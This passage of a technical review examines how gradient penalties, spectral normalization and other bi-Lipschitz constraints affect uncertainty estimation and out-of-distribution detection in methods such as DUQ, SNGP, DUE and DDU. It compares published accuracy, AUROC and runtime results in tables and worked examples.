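Ordinary training needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. DUQ's loss already contains a gradient with respect to the input, and training has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. Each update takes four steps:

1. Run the network forward to get the class scores.
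2. Run backwards from the summed scores to the pixels to get the input gradient, and keep a record of these calculations.
3. Compute the penalty and add it to the classification loss.
4. Run backwards from the total loss to the weights, through the forward pass and also through the calculations of step 2.

Suppose the network has a single weight w and its score is wx. Step 2 gives an input gradient of w, so the penalty is λ(w² − 1)². Step 4 differentiates this with respect to w and gets 4λw(w² − 1). At w = 0.5 the derivative is −1.5λ, so gradient descent increases w towards 1. At w = 0 the derivative is zero, so the penalty does not change a score that is constant in x.

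*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes the large computational overhead of the method to this double differentiation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) measured the time for one epoch, a single pass through the training data:

| Model | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 21 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 27 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 103 |
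| Ensemble of five softmax classifiers | 105 |

The gradient penalty makes training almost four times slower, which removes nearly all of DUQ's speed advantage over an ensemble. After training, the penalty no longer applies, and DUQ is 25% slower than a single softmax classifier and about four times faster than the ensemble.

### What a gradient norm of 1 leaves open

The function f(x1, x2) = x1 has gradient (1, 0) everywhere. This gradient has norm 1, so the two-sided penalty is zero even though the function does not depend on x2.

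Wherever a single-output function has a nonzero gradient, it changes fastest along the gradient and, to first order, doesn't change in perpendicular directions. For a CIFAR-10 image, penalizing gradient norms below 1 therefore encourages sensitivity in one direction but not in the other 3,071. Penalizing norms above 1 is a stronger constraint, because a gradient norm of at most 1 limits the rate of change in every direction at that point.

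The penalty also constrains the gradient only at the training points. If these are the whole numbers and f(x) = sin(2πx)/(2π), the slope of f is cos(2πx), which equals 1 at every training point, so the penalty is zero. But f is 0 at all of these points, so it maps all the training data to the same value.

Even where the penalty applies, it is a soft constraint, so training can trade a larger penalty for a smaller classification loss.

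DUQ penalizes the gradient of the sum of the class scores, which can hide changes in the individual scores. If one class's score has the gradient (2, 0) and another's has (−2, 0), both scores change quickly but their sum stays the same.

The other complication is that the radial basis function is flat at its peak, so a gradient norm of 1 for the scores does not imply a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the features. For one feature at distance d from its centroid, the score is exp(−d²/2) and its slope has size d · exp(−d²/2). If the extractor stretches small input changes by a factor s, the gradient norm is s · d · exp(−d²/2). At d = 0, the norm is zero for any s. For the norm to be 1, s must be about 7.2 at d = 0.14, where the score is 0.99, and about 1.65 at d = 1.

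Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) reason that keeping the gradient away from zero stops the network from becoming locally constant, but they call this argument "speculative". They note that the penalty has no effect on directions perpendicular to the gradient and that collapse still seems mathematically possible. They keep the penalty because it works in their experiments and leave the explanation to future work.

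The flat peak suggests a partial explanation. Classification pulls training examples towards their centroids, and the closer they get, the more the extractor has to stretch small input changes to keep the gradient norm near 1. The score should then fall quickly as an input moves away from a training example along the gradient. Different training examples have different gradients, so together they might cover many directions. None of the experiments below test this explanation, and the extractor could still merge distant inputs even if it is correct.

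### Two moons with each version

The clearest evidence for the lower side comes from the two moons dataset. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on 1,000 points, with three layers of 20 units and λ = 1. They drew its certainty across the plane for each version of the penalty:

- Without a penalty, the network was certain even far from the data.
- The one-sided penalty brought no improvement. With it, as without any penalty, regions of high certainty stuck out well beyond the crescents.
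- With the two-sided penalty, the network was certain on the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, including in the gap between them.

The network had no residual connections, so they can't account for the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the one-sided formula also leaves out the outer square, which makes it penalize steep gradients less. The pictures also depended on the length scale, which had to lie between 0.05 and 0.5, although accuracy didn't depend on it.

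Two moons is an easy case for a penalty that controls one direction, because the plane has only two.

### FashionMNIST and the choice of λ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) then trained a three-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST, with five runs for each value of λ. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting each set of unfamiliar images:

| λ | Accuracy | NotMNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
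| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

On MNIST, the best setting raises the AUROC by only 0.007 over no penalty, equal to the standard deviation between runs at that setting. From λ = 0.2 upwards, the penalty makes detection worse. DUQ's large advantage on this task comes from its output layer. The same architecture reached an AUROC of 0.843 with a softmax output and 0.948 with DUQ's distances, before any penalty.

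The table also shows that λ is hard to choose. Accuracy is a poor guide because it tends to fall as λ rises, and tuning on the unfamiliar test images would be cheating. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the value that worked best on a third dataset, NotMNIST, and noted that it was also best on MNIST. But λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 are tied to three decimals on NotMNIST, and choosing 0.5 would have given 0.932 on MNIST, worse than using no penalty.

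For CIFAR-10, they chose the λ whose uncertainty scores best separated correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones. They prefer this method because it needs no unfamiliar data, and a developer rarely has examples of the unusual inputs that will turn up after deployment.

### CIFAR-10

The penalty mattered much more on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the results were:

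| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| DUQ, λ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five softmax classifiers | not given | 0.933 |

Without the penalty, DUQ detects unfamiliar images less well than an ordinary classifier. The penalty raises the detection score by 0.066, roughly twice the standard deviation of the unpenalized runs, and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, so pulling them all towards one centroid encourages more collapse.

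This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but not that its lower side does. The image experiments compare the two-sided penalty only with no penalty, so the upper side might account for some or all of the gain.

A year later, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) compared DUQ with newer methods on the same pair of datasets, using the 28-layer Wide ResNet and five runs each:

| Method | Relative runtime | Accuracy | AUROC |
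|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |

DUQ's AUROC gain over the standard network shrinks to 0.008, about the size of the standard error. SNGP has the same AUROC as DUQ, higher accuracy, and less than a third of the runtime. DUQ is 1.3 points less accurate than the standard network, probably mostly because of the penalty, since DUQ without it matched the softmax classifier in the ResNet-18 experiment.

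By then the group had switched from the gradient penalty to spectral normalization in DUE. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) describe the penalty as easy to implement, but say that its effectiveness and the stability of training depend on its weight in the loss. They found spectral normalization more stable.

### An attempt with larger networks

In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) tried to train DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it didn't converge to a model of reasonable quality. They wanted DUQ as a baseline for NUQ, their method for estimating uncertainty from the labels and density of nearby training features.

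They believed the gradient penalty was the cause and replaced it with spectral normalization. Even then, they first trained only DUQ's output layer on top of a pretrained extractor. Training the whole network required careful tuning of the length scale, centroid momentum and learning rate, but it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 0.836 to 0.887.

Kotelevskii and colleagues didn't isolate the penalty's effect, and DUQ has other features that scale badly. At the 512 by 512 size used for CIFAR-10, its weight matrices for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would hold 262 million weights. DUQ's loss also treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so every ImageNet example has one "yes" label and 999 "no" labels.

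The results after the switch suggest that the penalty wasn't the only source of instability. The fully trained DUQ's AUROC against SVHN had a standard deviation of 0.063 over three seeds, compared with 0.016 for DDU. Residual connections don't seem to be the obstacle either, since DUQ had trained with its penalty on both a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet.

### Penalizing the whole Jacobian

Computing the exact Jacobian of 512 features takes 512 backward passes, one per row. This makes it difficult to penalize the features themselves, although doing so would seem more natural than penalizing the summed scores.

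In an appendix, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) tried an estimate that needs less computation, for both the features and the vector of class scores. They drew a random vector v, took its dot product with the network's output and computed the gradient of the result in a single backward pass. If the entries of v are random signs, the squared length of this gradient equals, on average, the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values.

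A single draw can be far from that average. Suppose both rows of a Jacobian are (1, 0). The gradient is (2, 0) when v = (1, 1), with squared length 4, and zero when v = (1, −1). The squared length averages 2, but no draw gives that value.

Both versions sometimes produced good uncertainty on two moons. Using the same random vector for every example in a batch reduced the noise and worked on two moons, but gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets, as did the reversible extractor. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore kept the summed scores, although they saw no theoretical reason to prefer them.

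Fixing the sum of squared singular values wouldn't prevent collapse either. The map from (x1, x2) to (x1, 0) has singular values 1 and 0, so the sum is 1 and a penalty with that target would be zero. A stricter penalty could push every row of the Jacobian towards length 1 and make the rows perpendicular. But with 512 features and 3,072 pixel values, there would still be at least 2,560 independent directions in which changing the input leaves the features unchanged to first order.

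### Penalizing pairs of inputs

One could also penalize the bi-Lipschitz inequality directly on sampled pairs. For inputs x and y, let r be the distance between their features divided by the distance between the inputs. The loss for the pair would be

max(0, L1 − r)² + max(0, r − L2)².

Unlike a gradient, r compares points a finite distance apart. In the sine example, r = 0 for any two training points, so the loss detects the collapse that the gradient penalty misses. It also detects that f(x1, x2) = x1 does not depend on x2 when a sampled pair differs only in x2. The loss needs no second backward pass, and a batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs.

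Such a loss is still a soft constraint and applies only to the sampled pairs. If both inputs come from the training set, it doesn't directly constrain the distance between a familiar and an unfamiliar input. It also conflicts with classification, which tends to pull images of the same class together, so L1 can't be too high.

### Penalizing singular values

The "bi-Lipschitz regularization" that Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025) propose in *Distance-informed Neural Processes* sounds like a loss on pairs of inputs, but it acts on the weights. A neural process makes its predictions from a small set of labelled examples that it receives along with the input. In this version, the weight of each example depends on the distance between its features and those of the input, so collapsed features would mislead it. For each layer, with smallest singular value s and largest S, the loss adds

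max(0, m − s)² + max(0, S − M)².

The method extends the idea of spectral normalization to networks without residual connections. An iterative algorithm approximates s and S. The main experiments use the limits m = 0.1 and M = 1.

The lower limit is weak. A layer that erases a direction, with s = 0, adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss, whereas a layer with S = 3 adds 4. Ten layers that each just meet the lower limit can shrink a distance to 10⁻¹⁰ of its original value, before counting the activations.

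Layers that reduce the dimension can violate the lower limit without penalty, because the algorithm uses the smaller of WWᵀ and WᵀW. For the one-row matrix (1 0), WWᵀ is the single number 1, so s and S both equal 1 and the loss is zero. This matrix computes f(x1, x2) = x1, which DUQ's penalty also fails to rule out.

Venkataramanan and Denzler compared their loss with other regularizers in the same model, using VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, as the extractor. The familiar data was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar data CIFAR-100. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), for which 100 is perfect, and averaged ten runs:

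| Regularization | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 4.2% | 87.9 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.9% | 3.2% | 88.9 |
| Orthogonal regularization | 91.0% | 3.4% | 88.6 |
| Penalty on large spectral norms | 91.4% | 1.5% | 89.7 |
| Limits on both singular values | 92.0% | 1.1% | 90.6 |

The gradient penalty slightly improves calibration and detection but has the lowest accuracy in the table. The penalty on large spectral norms, which sets no lower limit, gives about two thirds of the two-sided loss's AUPR gain. Most of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how much this network stretches distances.

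The ranking depends on tuning. Venkataramanan and Denzler set the weight of their loss by hand, and the weight and limits in the table gave the highest AUPR in their trials on the same two datasets. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the AUPR was 88.1, below that of the gradient penalty. Tightening the limits so that all singular values had to equal 1 reduced accuracy to 89.9% and the AUPR to 88.7.

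## Controlled tests of whether the constraint improves uncertainty

SNGP, DUE and DDU each combine spectral normalization and residual connections with a special output layer or uncertainty score. If one of them detects unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary classifier, any of these parts could be responsible. Isolating the constraint's effect requires adding or removing it while keeping the network, output layer and score the same.

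The effect of spectral normalization is clearest in two dimensions. On the two moons dataset, a residual network with a Gaussian-process output was uncertain away from the data only if it also had spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues found the same on "two ovals", a pair of long, flat clusters that a straight line can separate. On real data, the effect is smaller and less consistent.

### Adding normalization and a Gaussian process separately

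Liu and colleagues also trained four versions of each real classifier: a plain network, one with spectral normalization, one with a Gaussian-process output, and one with both (SNGP). They trained each version ten times. The image classifiers were 28-layer Wide ResNets.

The text classifier was a BERT model that sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 kinds of service, and the unfamiliar inputs were requests that belong to none of them. The DNA classifier was a one-dimensional convolutional network trained on sequences from ten classes of bacteria. Its unfamiliar inputs came from 60 other classes, separated from the first ten by year of discovery, because a deployed classifier would meet newly discovered bacteria. The AUROCs were:

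| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Plain | Normalization | Gaussian process | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Assistant requests | Other requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
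| Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On images, nearly all of SNGP's advantage comes from the Gaussian process. With a linear output layer, spectral normalization changes the AUROC by at most 0.002. With a Gaussian process, it lowers the AUROC by 0.004 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and raises it by 0.011 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

The gain of 0.011 is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.02 for each version. If those spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009, so the data are consistent with either a small real gain or no gain.

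Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with dropout on at test time and with ensembles. With a Gaussian-process output, normalization again helped on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, by 0.015 and 0.010, and again hurt on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, by 0.007 and 0.003. These repeats may use some of the same trained networks, so the matching signs are weaker evidence than independent results would be.

Calibration follows the same pattern. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the Gaussian process reduced the expected calibration error from 0.258 to 0.059, and adding normalization left it almost unchanged at 0.060. On clean ImageNet photographs, normalization reduced the error slightly with a Gaussian process, from 0.017 to 0.013, but raised it with a linear output, from 0.032 to 0.079.

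The choice of uncertainty score had a larger effect than normalization. The image results above use the highest class probability to measure confidence. Liu and colleagues also tried the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the total size of the raw class scores, not only on their differences. It reached an AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.960 for SNGP in the table.

They also tested DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty with a Gaussian-process output. The AUROC was 0.939 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.777 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, well below the 0.964 and 0.835 of the same design without any constraint. The penalty, which helped in DUQ's own CIFAR-10 experiment, therefore didn't help with this output layer.

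### Why images, text and DNA might differ

On text and DNA, normalization raised the AUROC by 0.018 to 0.028 with either output layer, and its gain added to that of the Gaussian process. On DNA, the plain network's 0.640 plus 0.018 for normalization and 0.014 for the Gaussian process gives 0.672, exactly the result for SNGP. This is surprising if normalization works by preserving distances. A linear output layer ignores distance from the training data, so normalization should help mainly in combination with a Gaussian process, as it did on two moons.

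Ordinary regularization could explain the DNA result. Normalization made that classifier more accurate and cut its calibration error from 0.049 to 0.025, as expected if the plain network was overfitting. But better-preserved features could also help a linear output layer, so the additive pattern doesn't rule out an effect through distances.

The text result is also hard to attribute to distance preservation because the experiment normalized only one layer of BERT, near the output, which couldn't preserve distances through the rest of the network. With a linear output layer, the AUROC rose but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell from 0.757 to 0.733. The evidence for a benefit is better with a Gaussian process, where both measures improved and the AUPR rose from 0.831 to 0.880.

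The image experiments may also have tested a constraint too weak to matter. SNGP's spectral norm cap of 6 may rarely take effect in a Wide ResNet, especially because batch normalization undoes it for the first convolution in each branch. If so, the network should behave much like one without a cap.

What the input distance measures could also matter. In the usual encoding of DNA, each position holds a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for the other three. Two sequences that differ at k positions are then √(2k) apart, so the distance depends only on the number of substitutions, which is at least loosely tied to how closely related two bacteria are. Pixel distance has no comparable link to what a photograph shows. The link can fail even for DNA, because inserting one base at the start shifts every later base and can put two nearly identical sequences far apart.

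No experiment here varies the type of data while keeping the cap and the network fixed, so these explanations remain untested. The DNA task is also far from solved, since an AUROC of 0.672 means that a sequence from an unfamiliar class gets a lower uncertainty score than a familiar one about a third of the time.

### A large gain that comes with a different network

The most striking numbers in favour of the constraint come from van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2021. They trained two earlier deep kernel learning methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 and tested them against SVHN. Each method had one extractor that they labelled bi-Lipschitz and one that they labelled not bi-Lipschitz:

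| Method | VGG-19 | Wide ResNet with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

SV-DKL improved from chance level to nearly the best results in this literature, but the comparison changes both the architecture and the normalization, so the gain could come from either. The Wide ResNet has residual connections, which VGG-19 lacks, and is also a more accurate classifier.

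The comparison lacks a Wide ResNet without normalization. Liu and colleagues tested a close substitute, an unnormalized Wide ResNet with a Gaussian-process output, which reached 0.964 on the same pair of datasets. This suggests that the change in architecture explains most or all of the improvement. However, they approximate the Gaussian process differently. Deep kernel learning's training objective also rewards feature collapse, so normalization might help more there than in SNGP.

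A test by Mukhoti and colleagues has the same problem. They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST, which adds deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST, and used FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data. With DDU's feature density as the score, the AUROC was 0.714 for LeNet (a small convolutional network), 0.890 for VGG-16, and 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization.

The difference doesn't seem to come from the ResNet being a better classifier overall. When the score was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes, all three networks got results between 0.83 and 0.85. The ResNet's features therefore seem to separate the clothing from the digits better, but we still can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the residual connections and how much from normalization.

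### Separating the network from the normalization

The appendix to the DDU paper contains the test that separates them. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet and a VGG-16, each with and without spectral normalization, and scored all four with the same kind of feature density. They averaged 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 categories:

| Network | Normalization | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
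|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.743 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Wide ResNet | No | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.831 |

In VGG-16, normalization changes the AUROC by at most 0.004. In the Wide ResNet, it raises the AUROC by 0.018 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and by 0.050 on CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet. Both gains are several times larger than the reported margins of error.

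The theory predicts this pattern because VGG-16 has no residual connections. It is the best evidence on real images that normalization and residual connections work together. But DDU's coefficient of 3 is too high for the proof to apply, so the proof can't fully explain the result.

Mukhoti and colleagues call the effect of normalization minimal and suggest that the residual connections matter more. The CIFAR-10 results in the table support this, since replacing VGG-16 with an unnormalized Wide ResNet raises the AUROC against SVHN by 0.068. On CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, however, normalization raises the AUROC more than the change of network does (0.050 versus 0.038).

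Nor does the change of network isolate the residual connections. A Wide ResNet is also deeper than VGG-16 and more accurate. We can check whether its advantage depends on distances in feature space by looking at the entropy score, which doesn't use them. The next table gives the Wide ResNet's lead over VGG-16, both without normalization:

| Datasets | Lead with entropy | Lead with feature density |
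|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.007 | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet | 0.051 | 0.038 |

The Wide ResNet's lead is larger with entropy than with feature density in three of the four cases. In those three, it would apparently detect unfamiliar images better whether or not its features preserve distances. In the fourth, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the advantage appears almost entirely in the feature density, as one would expect if residual connections prevented feature collapse.

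The gains from normalization need a similar check. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, normalization left the Wide ResNet's density score unchanged but raised its entropy score from 0.774 to 0.854. Liu and colleagues found no such gain with the same architecture and datasets. Their plain network scored 0.799 and their normalized network scored 0.798. They used the highest class probability instead of the entropy, but the two measures usually give similar scores.

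Two other differences between the experiments could explain this. DDU caps the layers at 3 instead of 6, so its constraint is stronger. It also uses leaky ReLU and puts average pooling in the shortcuts. If the networks without normalization had ordinary activations and shortcuts, some of normalization's apparent gain in the first table comes from those changes.

Results on ImageNet also hint that architecture matters. Mukhoti and colleagues tested three networks on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs chosen because classifiers are confident about them. Using entropy to detect these photographs worked little better than guessing for all three. Using feature density instead raised the AUROC from 0.507 to 0.594 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.504 to 0.632 for a wider version of it, but only from 0.505 to 0.517 for VGG-16. The residual networks clearly have more informative features for this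 task, but they differ from VGG-16 in many ways.

The cleanest test of residual connections would remove only the shortcuts from a network, but this is difficult because deep networks train poorly without them. The ResNet-18 experiments in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* also suggest that residual connections are the main factor.

### Making the constraint stronger or weaker

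If the constraint improves uncertainty, a stronger constraint should improve it more, at least until it starts to harm the classifier. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tests this by training four methods on MNIST with different regularization strengths and then rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees. It measures whether each method is more uncertain about the digits it misclassifies, using a score called rAULC. This score is 0 if the uncertainty scores order the predictions no better than chance, and 1 if every correct prediction ranks as more certain than every wrong one.

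The rank correlation between regularization strength and this measure was 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ, which all use a bi-Lipschitz constraint. It was 0.96 for MIR, which doesn't. The paper concludes that the strength of a bi-Lipschitz constraint is not strongly related to calibration or OOD detection, and suggests that Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful enough.

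The signs of the correlations for SNGP and DDU are hard to interpret. The experimenters varied the coefficient c, and a smaller c means a stronger constraint. If they correlated the measure with c itself, SNGP did better with a weaker constraint and DDU with a stronger one. If they correlated it with the strength of the constraint, the reverse is true. In both cases, the same constraint appears to help one method and harm the other.

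A more basic problem is that this experiment hardly tests a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The extractor was a plain network with three hidden layers and, as described, no residual connections, so capping its layers gives no lower bound. The search for the best coefficient, from 1 to 15, also included no value below 1. The weak correlations show that capping the layers of a small plain network has no reliable benefit, which agrees with the VGG-16 results.

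Missing shortcuts are probably not the only reason for the weak correlations, because Smith and colleagues found no clear benefit from normalization in residual networks either.

The method for choosing the constraint's strength also matters. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* uses the value with the lowest validation loss, which measures how well the network predicts familiar data. A constraint meant for unfamiliar data is unlikely to lower that loss, so this procedure favours weak constraints. It selected coefficients between 6 and 9 for the methods with spectral normalization, and a weight of 0 for DUQ's gradient penalty on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper's AUROC of 0.843 for DUQ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is therefore probably a result without the gradient penalty, and it is close to the original DUQ result without the penalty.

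### The same constraint with different scores

SNGP and DDU constrain the extractor in the same way, so differences between them come mostly from what they do with the features. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* compares how well they separate correct from incorrect predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 0.833 for SNGP, 0.782 for the entropy of an ordinary classifier and 0.673 for DDU. On images from a driving simulator with changing light and rain, where the classifier labels every pixel, the AUROC was 0.853 for SNGP, 0.854 for entropy and 0.467 for DDU, which is worse than guessing.

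This doesn't mean that DDU's features had collapsed. Feature density measures how unusual an input is, and an unusual image can still be easy to classify. A cat photographed in strange light may be unlike every training image and still look nothing like a dog. SNGP's uncertainty comes from its class probabilities, so it also reflects how close the classes are to each other. A distance-preserving extractor would not remove this difference. Mukhoti and colleagues use density only to detect unfamiliar inputs and rely on the class probabilities for familiar ones.

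DDU's results on its intended task also depend heavily on training. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.948, while *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* reports 0.663. The second paper's classifiers were several points less accurate and were trained differently. The 0.285 gap is far larger than any effect of spectral normalization in the controlled tests, so comparisons between papers can't settle whether the constraint helps.

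### Keeping information without preserving distances

Some methods try to prevent feature collapse without bounding the distances between features. MIR trains a decoder network to reconstruct the image from its features. If two training images had the same features, the decoder would reconstruct both identically, so the loss penalizes giving different images the same features.

DCU uses contrastive learning instead. It makes altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the extractor to give copies of the same photograph similar features and different photographs different features. It then trains the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss.

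MIR and DCU both score inputs by feature density, as DDU does, so comparing the three methods comes close to comparing their kinds of regularization. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* reports these AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SNGP and an ensemble for reference:

| Method | How it regularizes the features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | Spectral normalization | 0.663 | 0.638 |
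| MIR | Reconstruction | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | Contrastive learning | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Ensemble | None | 0.937 | 0.758 |

DCU's training works against a lower bound based on pixel distance. A crop or a change of colour can move an image a long way in pixel space, but DCU learns to keep the features nearly the same. It still detects unfamiliar images best in this comparison, which suggests that preserving differences between photographs is more useful than preserving differences between pixels.

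The comparison is unfair to DDU because it does much better elsewhere. DCU also trained for longer with more data augmentation, and its classifier was the most accurate. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the order was different, and DDU scored 0.764, DCU 0.755 and MIR 0.663. The results show that a network can detect unfamiliar images well without a bi-Lipschitz constraint, but they don't show that contrastive learning or reconstruction is better in general.

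### A newer benchmark of whole methods

A benchmark from 2026 compares constrained methods with plain networks under one protocol. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty estimation, tested more than 20 methods with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, and "far" ones, such as photographs of textures, are easier to distinguish from them. The AUROCs are averages over three runs:

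| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Plain network, temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP scores below the plain network in all four columns. DDU scores above it in three and almost 0.1 below it in the fourth, near images for ImageNet. Temperature scaling doesn't change the features, since it only divides the class scores by a single number chosen after training, but it does better than both constrained methods on ImageNet.

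These studies compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the constraint. The plain network also has residual connections, so its results already include any benefit from them. Hofman and colleagues also started their ImageNet networks from pretrained weights and trained them for only 20 more epochs. Spectral normalization may affect already formed features less than it would affect features trained from scratch. SNGP's spectral norm cap was again 6.

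In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label next. This also tests uncertainty scores, because good scores should identify the most informative examples. Hofman and colleagues averaged CIFAR-10 accuracy over successive rounds of labelling. Random choice gave 0.794, SNGP 0.739, DDU 0.814 and DUQ 0.824. A plain network reached 0.815 when the program chose images whose two most probable classes were nearly tied, so DDU had no advantage over it and DUQ had only a small one.

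DDU did much better in a test that Mukhoti and colleagues designed to include many ambiguous examples. The program chose digits to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. The class probabilities for an ambiguous digit are uncertain, but labelling it improves the classifier little. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits, while a softmax classifier that used entropy never got above about 50%. The feature density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU, which is consistent with the theory. But SNGP, which has the same kind of constraint, did much worse too, so on this task a constrained extractor was not enough without a score that is unaffected by ambiguity.

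## Costs in accuracy, training stability and computing time

Spectral normalization with a loose cap barely reduces accuracy and adds little computing time. A cap tight enough to give a useful distance bound can reduce accuracy a lot, depending on the depth and design of the network.

### Why a tight cap reduces accuracy

A residual block changes the difference between two inputs by at most α times the length of that difference. As α approaches zero, the block approaches the identity, and the features become nearly a copy of the input. With 12 blocks and α = 0.01, every distance between features is within 13% of the distance between the inputs, so the output layer must do almost all of the classification.

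Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1 in the plane and the other lies on a ring of radius 2 around it. No straight line separates them. Now give the network a third coordinate that starts at 0, and let each branch add α times the distance from the centre to it. Such a branch has Lipschitz constant α. After 12 blocks the third coordinate is at most 12α on the disc and exactly 24α on the ring, so a flat plane separates the classes with a gap of 12α:

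| α of each branch | Gap between the classes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1/12 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 |

The classes stay separable at every α above zero, but at α = 0.01 the output layer needs weights 50 times as large as at α = 0.5 to give equally confident predictions. Training may not reach weights that large, particularly if it penalizes them. More depth can make up for a small α, since 600 blocks with α = 0.01 give the same gap between the classes as 12 blocks with α = 0.5.

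### How designers choose c

Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest c that keeps the accuracy of the original network, and van Amersfoort and colleagues chose c = 3 for DUE in the same way. Liu and colleagues' values of c depend mostly on the type of layer. They used 6 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 10 for the DNA classifier and 0.95 for the single dense layer that they normalized in BERT.

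They didn't quite follow their own advice in their experiments. They searched for the c and the kernel amplitude (the scale of the Gaussian process's variance) that gave the lowest negative log-likelihood on validation data. This loss depends on the probability the network gives the correct class, so using it can lead to a different c than comparing accuracies would.

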